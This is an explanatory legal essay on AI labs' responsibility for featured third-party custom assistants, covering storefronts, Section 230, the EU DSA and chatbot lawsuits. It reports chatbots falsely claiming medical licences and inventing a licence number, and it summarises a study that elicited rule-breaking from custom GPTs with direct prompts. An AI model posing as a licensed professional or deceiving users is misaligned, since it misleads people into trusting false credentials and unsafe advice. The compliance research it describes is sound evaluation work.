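# What responsibility a model provider takes on by featuring third-party custom assistants

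## How assistant storefronts work and what featuring means

A custom assistant is a chatbot or plugin that an outside person or firm makes by adding instructions, files or tools to an AI company's model. Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, let outsiders publish these assistants in a storefront, a page or directory where users find and open them. The company usually features some of them by promoting them on a front page, in a ranking or through suggestions in its own chatbot. When a featured assistant harms someone, it is not obvious who should be held responsible. Courts and regulators have worked out rules for publishers, marketplaces and app stores, but it is unclear how far those rules apply to a company that also makes the model generating the answers.

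An assistant storefront involves three parties. The lab makes the model and runs the storefront. The builder, often called the developer or operator in industry documents, configures and publishes an assistant. The user opens the assistant and asks it for something.

### What a custom assistant consists of

The simplest kind is the custom GPT, which OpenAI announced in late 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, the builder writes instructions that set the GPT's behaviour, tone, goals and limits. The builder can also add example prompts, upload reference files, switch on features such as web search, and connect the GPT to outside services. None of this changes the base model, meaning the lab's model without the builder's additions. When a user sends a message, the lab's servers give the model the builder's instructions, the message and any relevant passages from the files, and the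 model uses them to generate an answer.

Builders cannot read users' conversations with their GPTs. When a model is no longer available, OpenAI automatically switches the GPTs that ran on it to a similar current model. A GPT can therefore start answering differently even though its builder has changed nothing, and the builder may learn of the change only from testing or a complaint.

Plugins are replacing custom GPTs and can contain more. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* lists skills (written instructions and workflows), connected apps that reach a user's accounts on other services, templates for workplace administrators, and extensions that put interactive views into the conversation. Many plugins rely on an MCP server, a program that the model calls through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for linking models to outside software. The server typically runs on machines the builder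 controls, so part of such a plugin runs where OpenAI cannot see it. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, OpenAI stores the definitions of the server's tools but keeps no copy of its code.

Customer support follows the same split. For the plugin from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, OpenAI helps with installation, account linking and errors in ChatGPT. OpenAI cannot change, cancel or reverse a transaction, and refers users to Coinbase for that.

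### From the GPT Store to the plugin directory

OpenAI opened the GPT Store in January 2024. Users had by then made over 3 million GPTs, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*, but the store listed only those whose builders had opened them to everyone and verified a name or website. A community leaderboard showed popular and trending GPTs, and OpenAI separately featured a handful that it considered useful and impactful. The first batch included trail recommendations from AllTrails, a search tool for academic papers from Consensus, a coding tutor from Khan Academy and a design tool from Canva. Most of the first picks came from established organisations. OpenAI set up human and automated review, let users report GPTs, and planned to pay US builders based on how much people used their GPTs.

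OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* describes automatic checks that a GPT may go through before it becomes public. After publication, the builder can still edit a draft and press a button to apply the changes to the live version.

A second storefront followed on 17 December 2025, when OpenAI began taking submissions for apps, which let ChatGPT users order groceries or search for an apartment within a conversation. Users could browse featured apps or search for any published one, according to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI was also building a separate set of plugins for Codex, its coding agent. In 2026 it combined the two collections into one plugin directory, according to the software vendor Alpic.

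OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs. Its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for affected Enterprise workspaces, the accounts that large organisations hold. Those workspaces have been unable to create new GPTs since 26 October. The retirement date is later for workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, and for those with an approved deferral. OpenAI's help pages have given 11 February 2027 as the later date. Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a guide checked against the vendors' pages on 4 December 2026, gives 28 February, so OpenAI appears to have moved it.

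According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, the transition affects all plans, but the detailed dates are for Enterprise. Users on other plans have to go by the notice for their own account. Personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs, though existing GPTs still run. A public GPT made in an affected Enterprise workspace follows the Enterprise timetable even for someone who uses it from a personal account, and that person isn't guaranteed access to the plugin that replaces it.

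Google is making a similar change. Skills will replace its Gems, custom versions of the Gemini chatbot, no sooner than 1 March 2027 for business customers and 1 June 2027 for education, Comms With AI reports. In November 2026, Google moved Gems into the Gemini app's settings, which is not a prominent place to display them. Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude now accept skill files as well. Google and Microsoft build their skills on the same file format, SKILL.md, and OpenAI's plugin packages also use files of that name. With some adaptation, one builder's instructions could run on several labs' models, and one lab might feature them while another only lists them.

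### Six acts that all look like promotion

People often use "promotes" for quite different things a lab can do with an assistant, and what the lab has told the user depends on which of them it did.

Listing is the least a storefront does for an assistant, making it findable but giving it no special prominence. In OpenAI's plugin directory, builders decide when to publish a plugin that has passed review. Users can then reach it through a direct link or by searching for its name, but they may not come across it by browsing, because only plugins that OpenAI selects appear on the directory's main pages. OpenAI tells builders who cannot find their own plugin in the directory to search for its exact name.

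A popularity ranking orders assistants by what users do, such as how often they open each one. The GPT Store's leaderboard worked this way, and the plugin directory has a category called Popular. An assistant can rise in the ranking without anyone at the lab having looked at it, but the lab chose to have a ranking and decided what it would measure.

People at the lab choose the staff picks. The first featured GPTs are the obvious example. OpenAI's documentation for Codex describes another, a category of highlighted plugins under the heading "Curated by OpenAI", so users can see who chose them. The name of the directory's New & Noteworthy category also suggests that someone chose its contents, but a formula could fill it too.

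The fourth act, suggesting a plugin that the user has not installed in the middle of a ChatGPT conversation, has no close equivalent in a bookshop. In 2025, OpenAI said its early experiments with this used conversational context, patterns of app use and user preferences as signals. A suggestion reaches one person at the moment of need, in the same window and the same voice as the lab's own answers. This differs from ChatGPT automatically using an installed plugin, which the user has already chosen. Because a model selects which plugin to suggest, builders have a reason to write descriptions that sway it, and OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibits text that manipulates how the model chooses among plugins.

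A verification badge shows that an assistant has been checked, but it does not necessarily move the assistant up the page. In OpenAI's directory, the word "verified" is easy to misread because it has two meanings. Every builder who submits a plugin must verify an identity, as an individual or as a business, which establishes who published the plugin. The "OpenAI Verified" badge marks plugins in a programme where OpenAI works with selected developers to review their plugins for quality, reliability and usefulness. OpenAI says the badge does not replace an organisation's own privacy, security or vendor review, but this caution appears on a help page that many people who see the badge will never read.

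Paid placement means that a builder pays for a more prominent position. Apple, for instance, sells ads in App Store search results. OpenAI's published plugin rules don't offer paid placement, and builders cannot request better placement. If a lab did sell placement, users would be wrong to assume that the top result was the best one.

A lab features an assistant by making it more prominent than listing alone would, whether staff or a ranking system chooses it. Rankings, staff picks and suggestions in conversation are all forms of featuring. A badge is closer to an endorsement, which is a statement or mark that people reasonably read as the lab's own approval. An assistant can be both featured and endorsed.

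### How OpenAI decides what to feature

Under OpenAI's published criteria, plugins that show "strong real-world utility and high user satisfaction" may be eligible for what it calls enhanced distribution, such as directory placement or proactive suggestions. OpenAI says few plugins get this when they are first published.

Safety and accuracy are minimum requirements for every listed plugin, not criteria for featuring. OpenAI requires results to be accurate and relevant, bars plugins that expose users to harm, and wants all plugins to suit a general audience that includes teenagers aged 13 and up. Under the published rules, then, a featured plugin has met the same safety requirements as any other and has pleased more people. OpenAI may well review featured plugins more closely, but it doesn't promise to in the criteria. High satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy in a field where users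 cannot easily tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Under the guidelines, plugins also should not imply that OpenAI made or endorsed them, and tool names should avoid words such as "official". This rule applies to builders and doesn't cover the impression OpenAI itself may create when it puts a plugin on a main page, has ChatGPT suggest it, or attaches a badge with OpenAI's name in it.

### Three kinds of duty and two legal protections

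"Responsibility" can mean at least three things here, and a lab can owe one of them without owing the others.

A lab's responsibility for a featured assistant can mean three different duties. The first is to pay for harm afterwards. This duty arises only once somebody has suffered a loss, and the dispute is over who caused it and who was at fault. The second is to take care beforehand by checking assistants, acting on complaints and removing dangerous ones. A lab can fail in this duty before anyone is harmed, or take every reasonable step and still see a user hurt. The third is to be truthful about what a label means. If a lab uses a badge to tell users it has tested an assistant when it hasn't, the badge is misleading even if the assistant works perfectly.

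Section 230, a US statute from 1996, is one of two legal rules that limit a lab's liability for other people's content. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It does not protect information that the service itself created or developed, even in part.

Under the hosting exemption in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a host is not liable for illegal content that its users store with it if the host doesn't know about the content or removes it promptly after finding out. A host can lose the exemption by playing an active role, meaning involvement that gives it knowledge of or control over the content.

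Both rules apply most directly to the duty to pay. Neither was written to address false badges, and a badge is the lab's own statement in any case.

### An example: the painkiller assistant

An invented case helps show what each rule would do. A small health publisher builds an assistant that answers questions about everyday painkillers. It passes the lab's review, users like it, and the lab features it on the main page of its storefront. A man with a bad back finds it there and asks how many 500 mg tablets of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) he can take in a day. The assistant tells him twelve, but the usual limit for a healthy adult is eight tablets, or 4 grams, and taking more can damage the liver.

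Suppose first that the error lies in the base model. The builder's instructions are sensible and its reference file gives the right ceiling, but the model still answers twelve. The builder did its part and, if the assistant is a custom GPT, cannot see the conversation where the error occurred.

The error could instead be in the builder's file. If someone at the publisher typed 6 grams in the table instead of 4, the model would reproduce the mistake. Review could in principle catch this, since the mistake was there from the start. But for a plugin with an MCP connection, OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* has the builder supply the test cases and their expected results, with five cases in which the plugin should work and three in which it should decline. A builder with a wrong table may well give the wrong expected result, and the plugin would then pass. To catch the error, a reviewer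 would have to know the correct dose or look it up.

In the last version, the error comes from a change made after review. The assistant is a plugin that fetches its figures from the builder's server. On the day of the review, the server returned 4 grams. Months later, the publisher updates its database and the server starts returning 6. Under OpenAI's rules, a change to live results needs no new scan or submission as long as the tool keeps to its published definition, and users get the change as soon as the builder deploys it. OpenAI scans the servers of published plugins daily, but the scan compares metadata, such as the tools' descriptions and input and output formats, with the approved versions. If the tool is still described as returning a maximum daily dose and still returns a number, the scan would not detect the change, and the assistant would have been chosen for the lab's main page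 based on answers it no longer gives.

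## Who produces what a custom assistant says

In all three versions of the painkiller example, the lab's own model generated the sentence that told the man to take twelve tablets. When someone installs a calorie counter from Apple's App Store, by contrast, Apple delivers code that another company wrote, and that code does the arithmetic. A custom assistant needs the lab's servers to run the lab's model for every message. A lab may therefore owe users something for an assistant's answers even before it features the assistant. How much it owes depends partly on how much the model and the builder each contribute to those answers.

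### How much of the behaviour comes from the base model

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested 782 custom GPTs from the GPT Store against three of OpenAI's rules for the store: no GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, no academic dishonesty and no compromising other people's privacy. To find GPTs that might break each rule, they searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "homework" and "hacking". The searches returned 821 GPTs, but they left out 39 that had no description or for which the test failed to finish.

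GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote five prompts for each GPT based on its title and description. The prompts were direct requests for something the rule forbids, with no role-play or trickery. GPT-4o also judged the answers, using the researchers' longer and more specific versions of the rules. Its verdicts matched a human annotator's on 39 of 40 sample answers. The researchers counted a GPT as non-compliant if any of its five answers broke the rule.

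By that standard, 459 GPTs (58.7%) failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones.

The 58.7% applies to the GPTs tested, not to the whole store. A search for "girlfriend" mostly returns GPTs that offer what the companionship rule forbids, and the study didn't cover health, law or finance. The one-violation rule also measures only whether a GPT can break one of OpenAI's rules, not how often it does. Rodriguez and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound because real users hold longer conversations and some try harder to get round the rules. That is reasonable for the GPTs they tested, but not for the whole store. Breaking one of OpenAI's rules also doesn't necessarily harm anyone. For example, a GPT that ghostwrites an essay breaks the rule on academic dishonesty, but the student who asked for the essay has little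 basis for a lawsuit.

The more useful result for dividing responsibility comes from a second test. The researchers sent the same prompts to ordinary ChatGPT, without any builder's additions, and completed the comparison for 688 of the 782 GPTs. With GPT-4 as the base model, the results were:

| | GPT-4 alone broke the rule | GPT-4 alone complied |
|---|---|---|
| **Custom GPT broke the rule** | 348 | 34 |
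| **Custom GPT complied** | 14 | 292 |

The custom GPT and the base model, GPT-4, got the same classification in 93% of cases. The custom GPT did worse in 34 cases and better in 14. Using GPT-4o as the base model gave almost identical numbers. Of the 382 custom GPTs that broke a rule in the GPT-4 comparison, 348 did so on a set of prompts that also led GPT-4 to break it.

One widely used GPT was described only as a tool for searching and summarizing documents, but it wrote a complete university essay when asked. A cybersecurity GPT gave instructions for a monitoring tool when the request mentioned network administration, but refused when the request mentioned a lack of consent. It gave instructions again when the request didn't mention consent. Neither builder seems to have intended these results, which appear to come from the underlying model.

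Even so, the comparison probably understates what builders contribute. GPT-4o wrote the prompts from each GPT's description, so part of the builder's idea reached the base model through the prompt. The pass-or-fail grade also hides differences of degree, since a model that goes along with the prompt once in five tries gets the same grade as a GPT that does so every time. Several romantic GPTs adopted explicit romantic personas or inserted links to outside companion services, which the base models did not do when given similar prompts. And OpenAI's rule prohibits GPTs *dedicated* to romantic companionship, which an affectionate reply doesn't make ChatGPT.

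GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also old models, so the failure rates may not hold for current assistants. The finding that builders inherit most of the model's behaviour is more likely to last, at least for assistants that consist mainly of written instructions. Builders produce a larger share of what an assistant says when it uses a plugin that fetches answers from their server.

The researchers also found almost no relationship between a GPT's number of chats and its compliance with the rules, so ranking GPTs by popularity would do little to filter out unsafe ones. Two of their four statistical tests found nothing significant, and the rank correlation was only 0.072, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match. They didn't compare GPTs that OpenAI's staff had featured with the rest.

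OpenAI replied five days after the researchers emailed their evidence. It expressed interest and pointed them to a public form for reporting GPTs one at a time, which was impractical for hundreds of them. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs were gone. Cost doesn't explain the low number, because the researchers had spent only $10.06 on model fees to test all 782 GPTs. But removing GPTs would fix only part of the problem, because if the base model gives the same answer, users can still get it from ChatGPT or a new GPT.

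### Whether a generated reply is "information provided by another"

In the United States, the division between model and builder matters because of Section 230. The argument that the statute doesn't protect a lab's generated replies has four premises:

1. Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided.
2. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it.
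3. The lab is responsible for the words its model composes.
4. The words the model composed contributed materially to whatever made the reply unlawful.

If all four premises hold, the lab is itself a provider of the harmful information and can't use the defence. The first two come from the text of the statute. Labs have more room to dispute the third and fourth.

One way to dispute the third is to argue that a model only remixes text that other people wrote. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, answers that this argument should fail whenever the false statement didn't exist until the chatbot produced it. The article also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out that people also make sentences out of words and patterns they have met before, and they can still be liable for defamation.

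A lab can also point to the user's part in prompting the reply. The legal scholar Jess Miers told Reason that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when it has reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately gets round them. Eric Goldman, a law professor who often writes about Section 230, has suggested that the law might come to treat the model and the user as some kind of co-creators. These arguments are strong when a user works to extract a defamatory story, but they don't help the lab much against the man with the bad back, who asked an ordinary question.

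Labs have a better argument with custom assistants. They can say that the builder's instructions and files are information provided by another. If a builder writes "always recommend twelve tablets" and the assistant does so, the falsehood came from the builder. This weakens the case for the fourth premise, because a model that merely passes on the builder's false statement may not have contributed much to what is wrong with it. It doesn't defeat the second premise, since two parties can each be partly responsible for the same reply.

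The closest US ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, decided in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the decision. The plaintiffs lost money in a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock, which scammers advertised on Facebook and Instagram. According to the complaint, the scammers used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that rewrites ads and generates new text and images with AI. Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers alone provided the offending content.

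Chief Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal court for Northern California, disagreed. He cited a test in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an ad about making 10% weekly returns. The tool produced additional ads that promised "steady weekly income with our proven system", a phrase the journalist had not supplied. Seeborg accepted that the tool wouldn't have written such text without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta."

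An advertiser using this tool is in much the same position as the builder of a custom assistant. Both supply an idea and some material, which the company's model turns into sentences. If the reasoning in *Bouck* is right, the builder's instructions don't make the model's new sentences someone else's information.

On the same day, Seeborg decided a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in Meta's favour. The plaintiffs argued only that Meta's algorithms had amplified the scammers' ads, and Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the claim. In Seeborg's view, a company can lose protection for text that its AI writes but keep it for promoting text that others wrote. Whether selection can count as a platform's own speech is a separate dispute. Using AI isn't enough to lose the protection. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the same court ruled for the social network X in 2024, in a case where the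 AI moderated posts but didn't write them.

In *Bouck*, a trial court ruled on what the plaintiffs had alleged, not on what they had proved. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests one possible reading of the decision, in which Section 230 covers verbatim copies of what a user supplied but not new material from a model. He also reports that the plaintiffs eventually lost. Seeborg dismissed the case in June because federal securities law bars state-law suits of this kind over false statements that lead people to buy shares. The plaintiffs had brought their case under that bar by arguing that Meta helped write the false ads. Without Section 230, a lab has one less defence, but the injured person must still show that the lab broke the law.

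In his March ruling, Seeborg also held that a jury could infer that Meta knew the ads were fraudulent, because they were absurd on their face and had passed its review. Meta objected that the review was largely automated, but Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use software. Goldman criticizes him for skipping the question of when a machine can be said to know something. A lab would find that question hard to avoid, because its systems process every reply but employees never read most of them.

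### Stored instructions and generated answers in the EU

The EU's hosting exemption raises a similar problem because it covers only what users store with the host. A builder's instructions and files fit this description well. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hosting service partly because it stores custom GPTs.

A generated answer fits the DSA's hosting rules less well, because neither the builder nor the user provided it. Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023) that these rules don't properly cover generated text, because the model, not the user, produces it. They wanted lawmakers to extend the DSA's main rules on content moderation to large generative AI models.

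Both views can be right about different parts of a custom assistant. A lab could be the host of the publisher's dosage table and the author of the sentence that the model writes from it. The exemption may not cover that sentence at all. Whether promotion gives the lab an active role, and so removes the exemption, would then matter only for the material the lab hosts.

A German court has taken this approach to AI-written search summaries. Techdirt, quoting a report in The Decoder, describes a 2026 case in which two Munich publishers complained about Google's AI Overviews, which had associated them with scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. None of the sources the overviews linked to made that connection. The Regional Court of Munich treated the overviews as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction. Its reasoning applies most easily when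 a model adds something its sources don't contain, and less easily when an assistant accurately repeats a builder's mistake.

### *Garcia* and the chatbot as a product

People harmed by a chatbot can also argue that the app was a defective product, which makes it less important who wrote the words. Megan Garcia argued this when she sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the app, most of them imitating *Game of Thrones* characters.

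Character.AI offers its own characters, and users can make and share others by entering a name, a description and a definition. Garcia alleged that these custom characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. A court has to assume the allegations are true at that stage of a lawsuit, but the 782-GPT study suggests that this one is plausible for assistants built the same way.

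In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included failing to confirm users' ages, giving characters human mannerisms and leaving users no way to exclude indecent content. Conway also held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, that they were in a position to control that risk, and that this was enough for a duty of care. That reasoning does not require the company to have promoted a particular character.

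The ruling is less useful on authorship. The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment and the argument that the app was a service, not a product, so Conway didn't decide whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's output. She was also "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech.

The claim against Google is relevant to any company whose model others build on. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration caused the defect. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI's design and supplied the computing power it needed to run. Conway found these allegations sufficient for the claim to proceed. Google's spokesperson responded that the company "did not create, design,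 or manage" the app or any component of it, according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide* (2025).

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, worries that this reasoning could make any company that lets others build on its model strictly liable for harm. Companies might then stop letting outsiders customize their models. Conway's test is narrower. She wrote that Garcia would have failed to allege a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But the narrower test offers little protection to a lab with an assistant storefront. Such a lab is more like Character Technologies than Google, because it supplies the model, runs it for every conversation and designs the interface.

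Goldman's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody can describe an app's defects without describing what the app does, so design can't be separated from expression. The two can be separated for some features, such as a missing age check, which is the same whatever a character says. The distinction is much less clear for a chatbot's manner of speaking, because that design consists largely of the words the chatbot produces.

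Promotion did come up in Garcia's claim of deceptive trade practices, where she alleged that the characters Character.AI recommended most often included some posing as mental health professionals. Conway cited both the characters' professional labels and the allegation about recommendations in finding that Garcia had adequately alleged deceptive conduct. However, Garcia hadn't alleged that her son believed the therapist characters were licensed. The claim survived because she had alleged that he believed the characters were real, so the ruling doesn't establish that recommending a false therapist is enough for liability.

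The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. The case ended without a ruling on how to divide responsibility between a company and the user who creates a character.

### Characters that claim to be doctors

Pennsylvania has since brought a case over false professional claims, again against Character Technologies rather than the person who made the character. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie from the many results. Its description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By 17 April 2026, Emilie had about 45,500 user interactions.

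The investigator told the character that he felt sad, empty and tired, and the character brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it answered that this was within its remit as a doctor. It later claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number.

This conversation shows how a person and a model can both contribute to a single falsehood. Whoever wrote the description presented Emilie as a psychiatrist. But the description mentions neither Pennsylvania nor a licence number, so the model probably made those up when the investigator asked.

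Pennsylvania argues that the company itself practises medicine unlawfully by allowing a character to pose to the public as a licensed doctor. When Governor Shapiro's administration announced the suit, it acknowledged that users can create characters that present themselves as professionals. The state still seeks an order against the company, which it can do under the Medical Practice Act without showing that anyone was injured. The complaint also doesn't depend on the company having featured the character, Emilie, since the investigator found it by searching. If the state's theory is right, a lab could be responsible for an assistant it has listed but not featured.

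The complaint gives only the state's side, and a court could still decide that the statute covers people and companies that treat patients, not a service that hosts role-play. The problem extends beyond Character.AI. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on five websites claimed to hold Pennsylvania medical licences when journalists prompted them. Kentucky had already sued Character Technologies in January, but over harm to children rather than false credentials. *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) calls that suit the first of its kind by a state.

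### Where featuring could matter in the painkiller example

The lab has the weakest case for blaming anyone else when the error lies in the base model, because its model produced both the wording and the mistake, much as Google's overviews made connections that weren't in their sources. The injured man would still have to prove his case. Courts generally don't treat information as a product, so under *Garcia* he would do better to challenge the design, for example by arguing that an assistant that gives doses should check them against a standard limit. Featuring the assistant would make little difference to this claim, because the lab's part in the answer is the same whether he found the assistant on the main page or by searching for its name. Featuring would, however, expose more people to the error.

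The lab is in a stronger position if the publisher typed 6 grams instead of 4 in its table. The model still converted the limit into tablets and wrote the sentence, but the lab can argue with some force that the harmful information came from the publisher. Featuring could matter here because it is the lab's own act. The lab runs its model on a bad file for any builder who uploads one, but by featuring this assistant it has also directed people to an assistant that relies on such a file.

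The same is true when the publisher's server starts returning the wrong figure months after review. The lab is even less involved in this mistake, since it has no copy of the new figure until the server returns it during a conversation. But if the assistant stays on the main page, the lab keeps directing people to it after the answers have changed. In the United States, *Suddeth* suggests that Section 230 may protect such promotion when the false information comes entirely from someone else. So a lab might keep its protection in the two versions where featuring could otherwise add most to its responsibility.

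## When choosing other people's content creates liability in the United States

Suppose a featured assistant's false information comes entirely from its builder, and the lab only chose to feature it. Most federal appeals courts that have considered similar choices have held that Section 230 protects them. One court disagrees, and its reasoning would affect some forms of featuring more than others. Even without Section 230, the lab might not be liable under ordinary law.

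### Conduits, distributors and publishers

Before Section 230, US courts handled cases about passing on other people's words mainly through defamation law, which bases a company's liability on how much control it has over the content.

A conduit, such as a telephone company, carries messages without choosing them. It generally isn't liable for the messages, even if it knows what they contain. In 1974, New York's highest court ruled for a telephone company whose customer had played defamatory recordings to callers, even though the person they defamed had complained to the company.

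A distributor, such as a bookshop or library, chooses what to stock but doesn't edit it. The distributor is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the material was unlawful.

A publisher, such as a newspaper, decides what to print and can edit it first. If it prints a defamatory letter, the law treats the publisher much as if it had written the letter. The person suing doesn't have to prove that the editors knew the letter was false, although the First Amendment now requires some fault, usually at least carelessness.

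The U.S. Supreme Court's 1959 decision in *Smith v. California* gives the rule for distributors some constitutional backing. A court had sentenced a Los Angeles bookseller to jail for having an obscene book in his shop, under a city ordinance that applied even if he didn't know what was in it. The justices struck the ordinance down, reasoning that a bookseller liable for every book on his shelves would stock only those he had inspected, so the public would lose lawful books as well as unlawful ones. But the case was criminal, and the justices didn't settle how much knowledge a state has to prove.

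Judge Peter Leisure applied the bookshop rule to an online service in *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991). CompuServe's subscribers could read Rumorville, a newsletter that another firm wrote and uploaded, and Cubby, a competitor of the newsletter, sued over statements in it. Leisure held that CompuServe had no more editorial control over the newsletter than a library or newsstand, and that it couldn't feasibly examine every publication it carried. Internet Library explains that Cubby lost because it had no evidence that CompuServe knew or had reason to know about the statements.

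A New York trial court reached the opposite result in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). An anonymous user of one of Prodigy's bulletin boards had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy promoted itself as a family service. It had content guidelines, used software to screen for offensive words and let board leaders delete posts. The judge held that this control made Prodigy a publisher.

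Together, the two rulings gave online services a reason not to moderate. A service that checked nothing was treated like a newsstand, while one that removed some offensive posts could be liable for any defamatory post it missed. Congress passed Section 230 the following year. According to the legislative history, one of the statute's specific purposes was to overrule *Stratton Oakmont*, as Goldman points out in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*. A lab that reviews assistants before publishing them is in a similar position to Prodigy, and without the statute its reviews could expose it to liability.

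In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court extended the protection to distributors. Kenneth Zeran had repeatedly told AOL about hoax posts that used his name and phone number to advertise offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing. The judges held that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so a complaint doesn't end the protection. On that reading, a lab could learn that the painkiller assistant's table is wrong, leave the assistant on its main page and still rely on Section 230. Some judges think *Zeran* was wrong and that Congress left the bookshop rule in place. If they are right, the lab's liability would depend heavily on what it knew.

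### Choosing, editing and approving

In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a handyman emailed Ton Cremers, who ran a website about stolen art, and claimed that Ellen Batzel, a lawyer he had worked for, owned paintings looted by the Nazis. Cremers made small edits, sent the message to his mailing list and posted it online. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that choosing among submissions and lightly editing them are part of publishing, so a law against treating someone as a publisher had to cover both activities.

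The judges still sent the case back, because the handyman said he had never meant his email for publication. A lab wouldn't face that issue with a builder who had submitted an assistant to its storefront. Judge Ronald Gould dissented in part and would have denied protection to anyone who took an active role in selecting the material. Under his approach, a lab could rarely rely on Section 230 for a staff pick.

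*Jones v. Dirty World* (2014) dealt with endorsing content as well as selecting it. A gossip website received thousands of submissions a day and published 150 to 200 of them. Its founder, Nik Richie, chose posts about Sarah Jones's sex life and added mocking comments. The trial judge held that Richie had adopted the posts as his own, and a jury awarded Jones $338,000. The Sixth Circuit overturned the award because endorsing a statement isn't the same as helping to create it. Richie could be liable for a defamatory comment of his own, but Jones's case was based on what the site's users had written.

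This means that a lab's message such as "we love this assistant" would not make the builder's false statements the lab's own. The lab would still be responsible for any false statement in its own message, but that is a separate kind of legal claim.

In these courts, a service loses its protection if it helps make the content unlawful. The Ninth Circuit set out this test, known as material contribution, in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website required people looking for a housemate to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, using menus it had written. It used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. The court held that the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory content. But the site kept its protection for discriminatory comments that some users wrote in a blank box, where they could write anything, because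 it hadn't asked for those comments.

A lab could fail this test if its submission form required everyone building a health assistant to pick a promise of guaranteed results from a menu. Putting the painkiller assistant on the main page is different because it leads more people to see the wrong dose but doesn't cause the error.

These cases involved people choosing posts or a site designing a form. *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) extended the protection to ranking by algorithm. The daughter of Clementa Pinckney, a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting, alleged that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the killer. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claims. The majority reasoned that newspapers also arrange their pages to attract readers and are still publishers when they do. *Suddeth*, the Facebook ad case, had the same outcome a year later.

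### The argument in *Anderson v. TikTok*

Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok showed her a "Blackout Challenge" video on her For You page, its personalised feed. She tried the challenge and accidentally hanged herself. Her mother alleged that TikTok knew about the challenge and that its algorithm was recommending such videos to children. In August 2024 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that Section 230 didn't bar her claims over the recommendation. The majority's argument can be set out in four steps:

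1. Section 230 protects a service only against claims over information that someone else provided.
2. A platform that selects and arranges other people's content is expressing something of its own, as the Supreme Court had recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* the month before.
3. If the selection is the platform's own expression under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own information under Section 230.
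4. TikTok selected the video for Nylah, and her mother was suing over that selection.

Few people dispute the limit to other people's information.

The reliance on *Moody* is less well supported. That case concerned Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms could moderate posts. The majority treated content moderation as protected editorial discretion, but said in a footnote that it was not considering feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett separately questioned whether an algorithm that just shows each user what it predicts they will like expresses anything.

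In August 2026, Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, refused to block a California law on children's access to personalised feeds. He found that Meta, YouTube and TikTok had not shown, at that early stage, that their feeds were expressive. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacks the decision for not treating recommendation as editorial judgment. If Davila is right, the reasoning in *Anderson* may not apply to TikTok's own feed. It would still apply when an employee picks plugins for a lab's front page, because that is plainly an editorial judgment.

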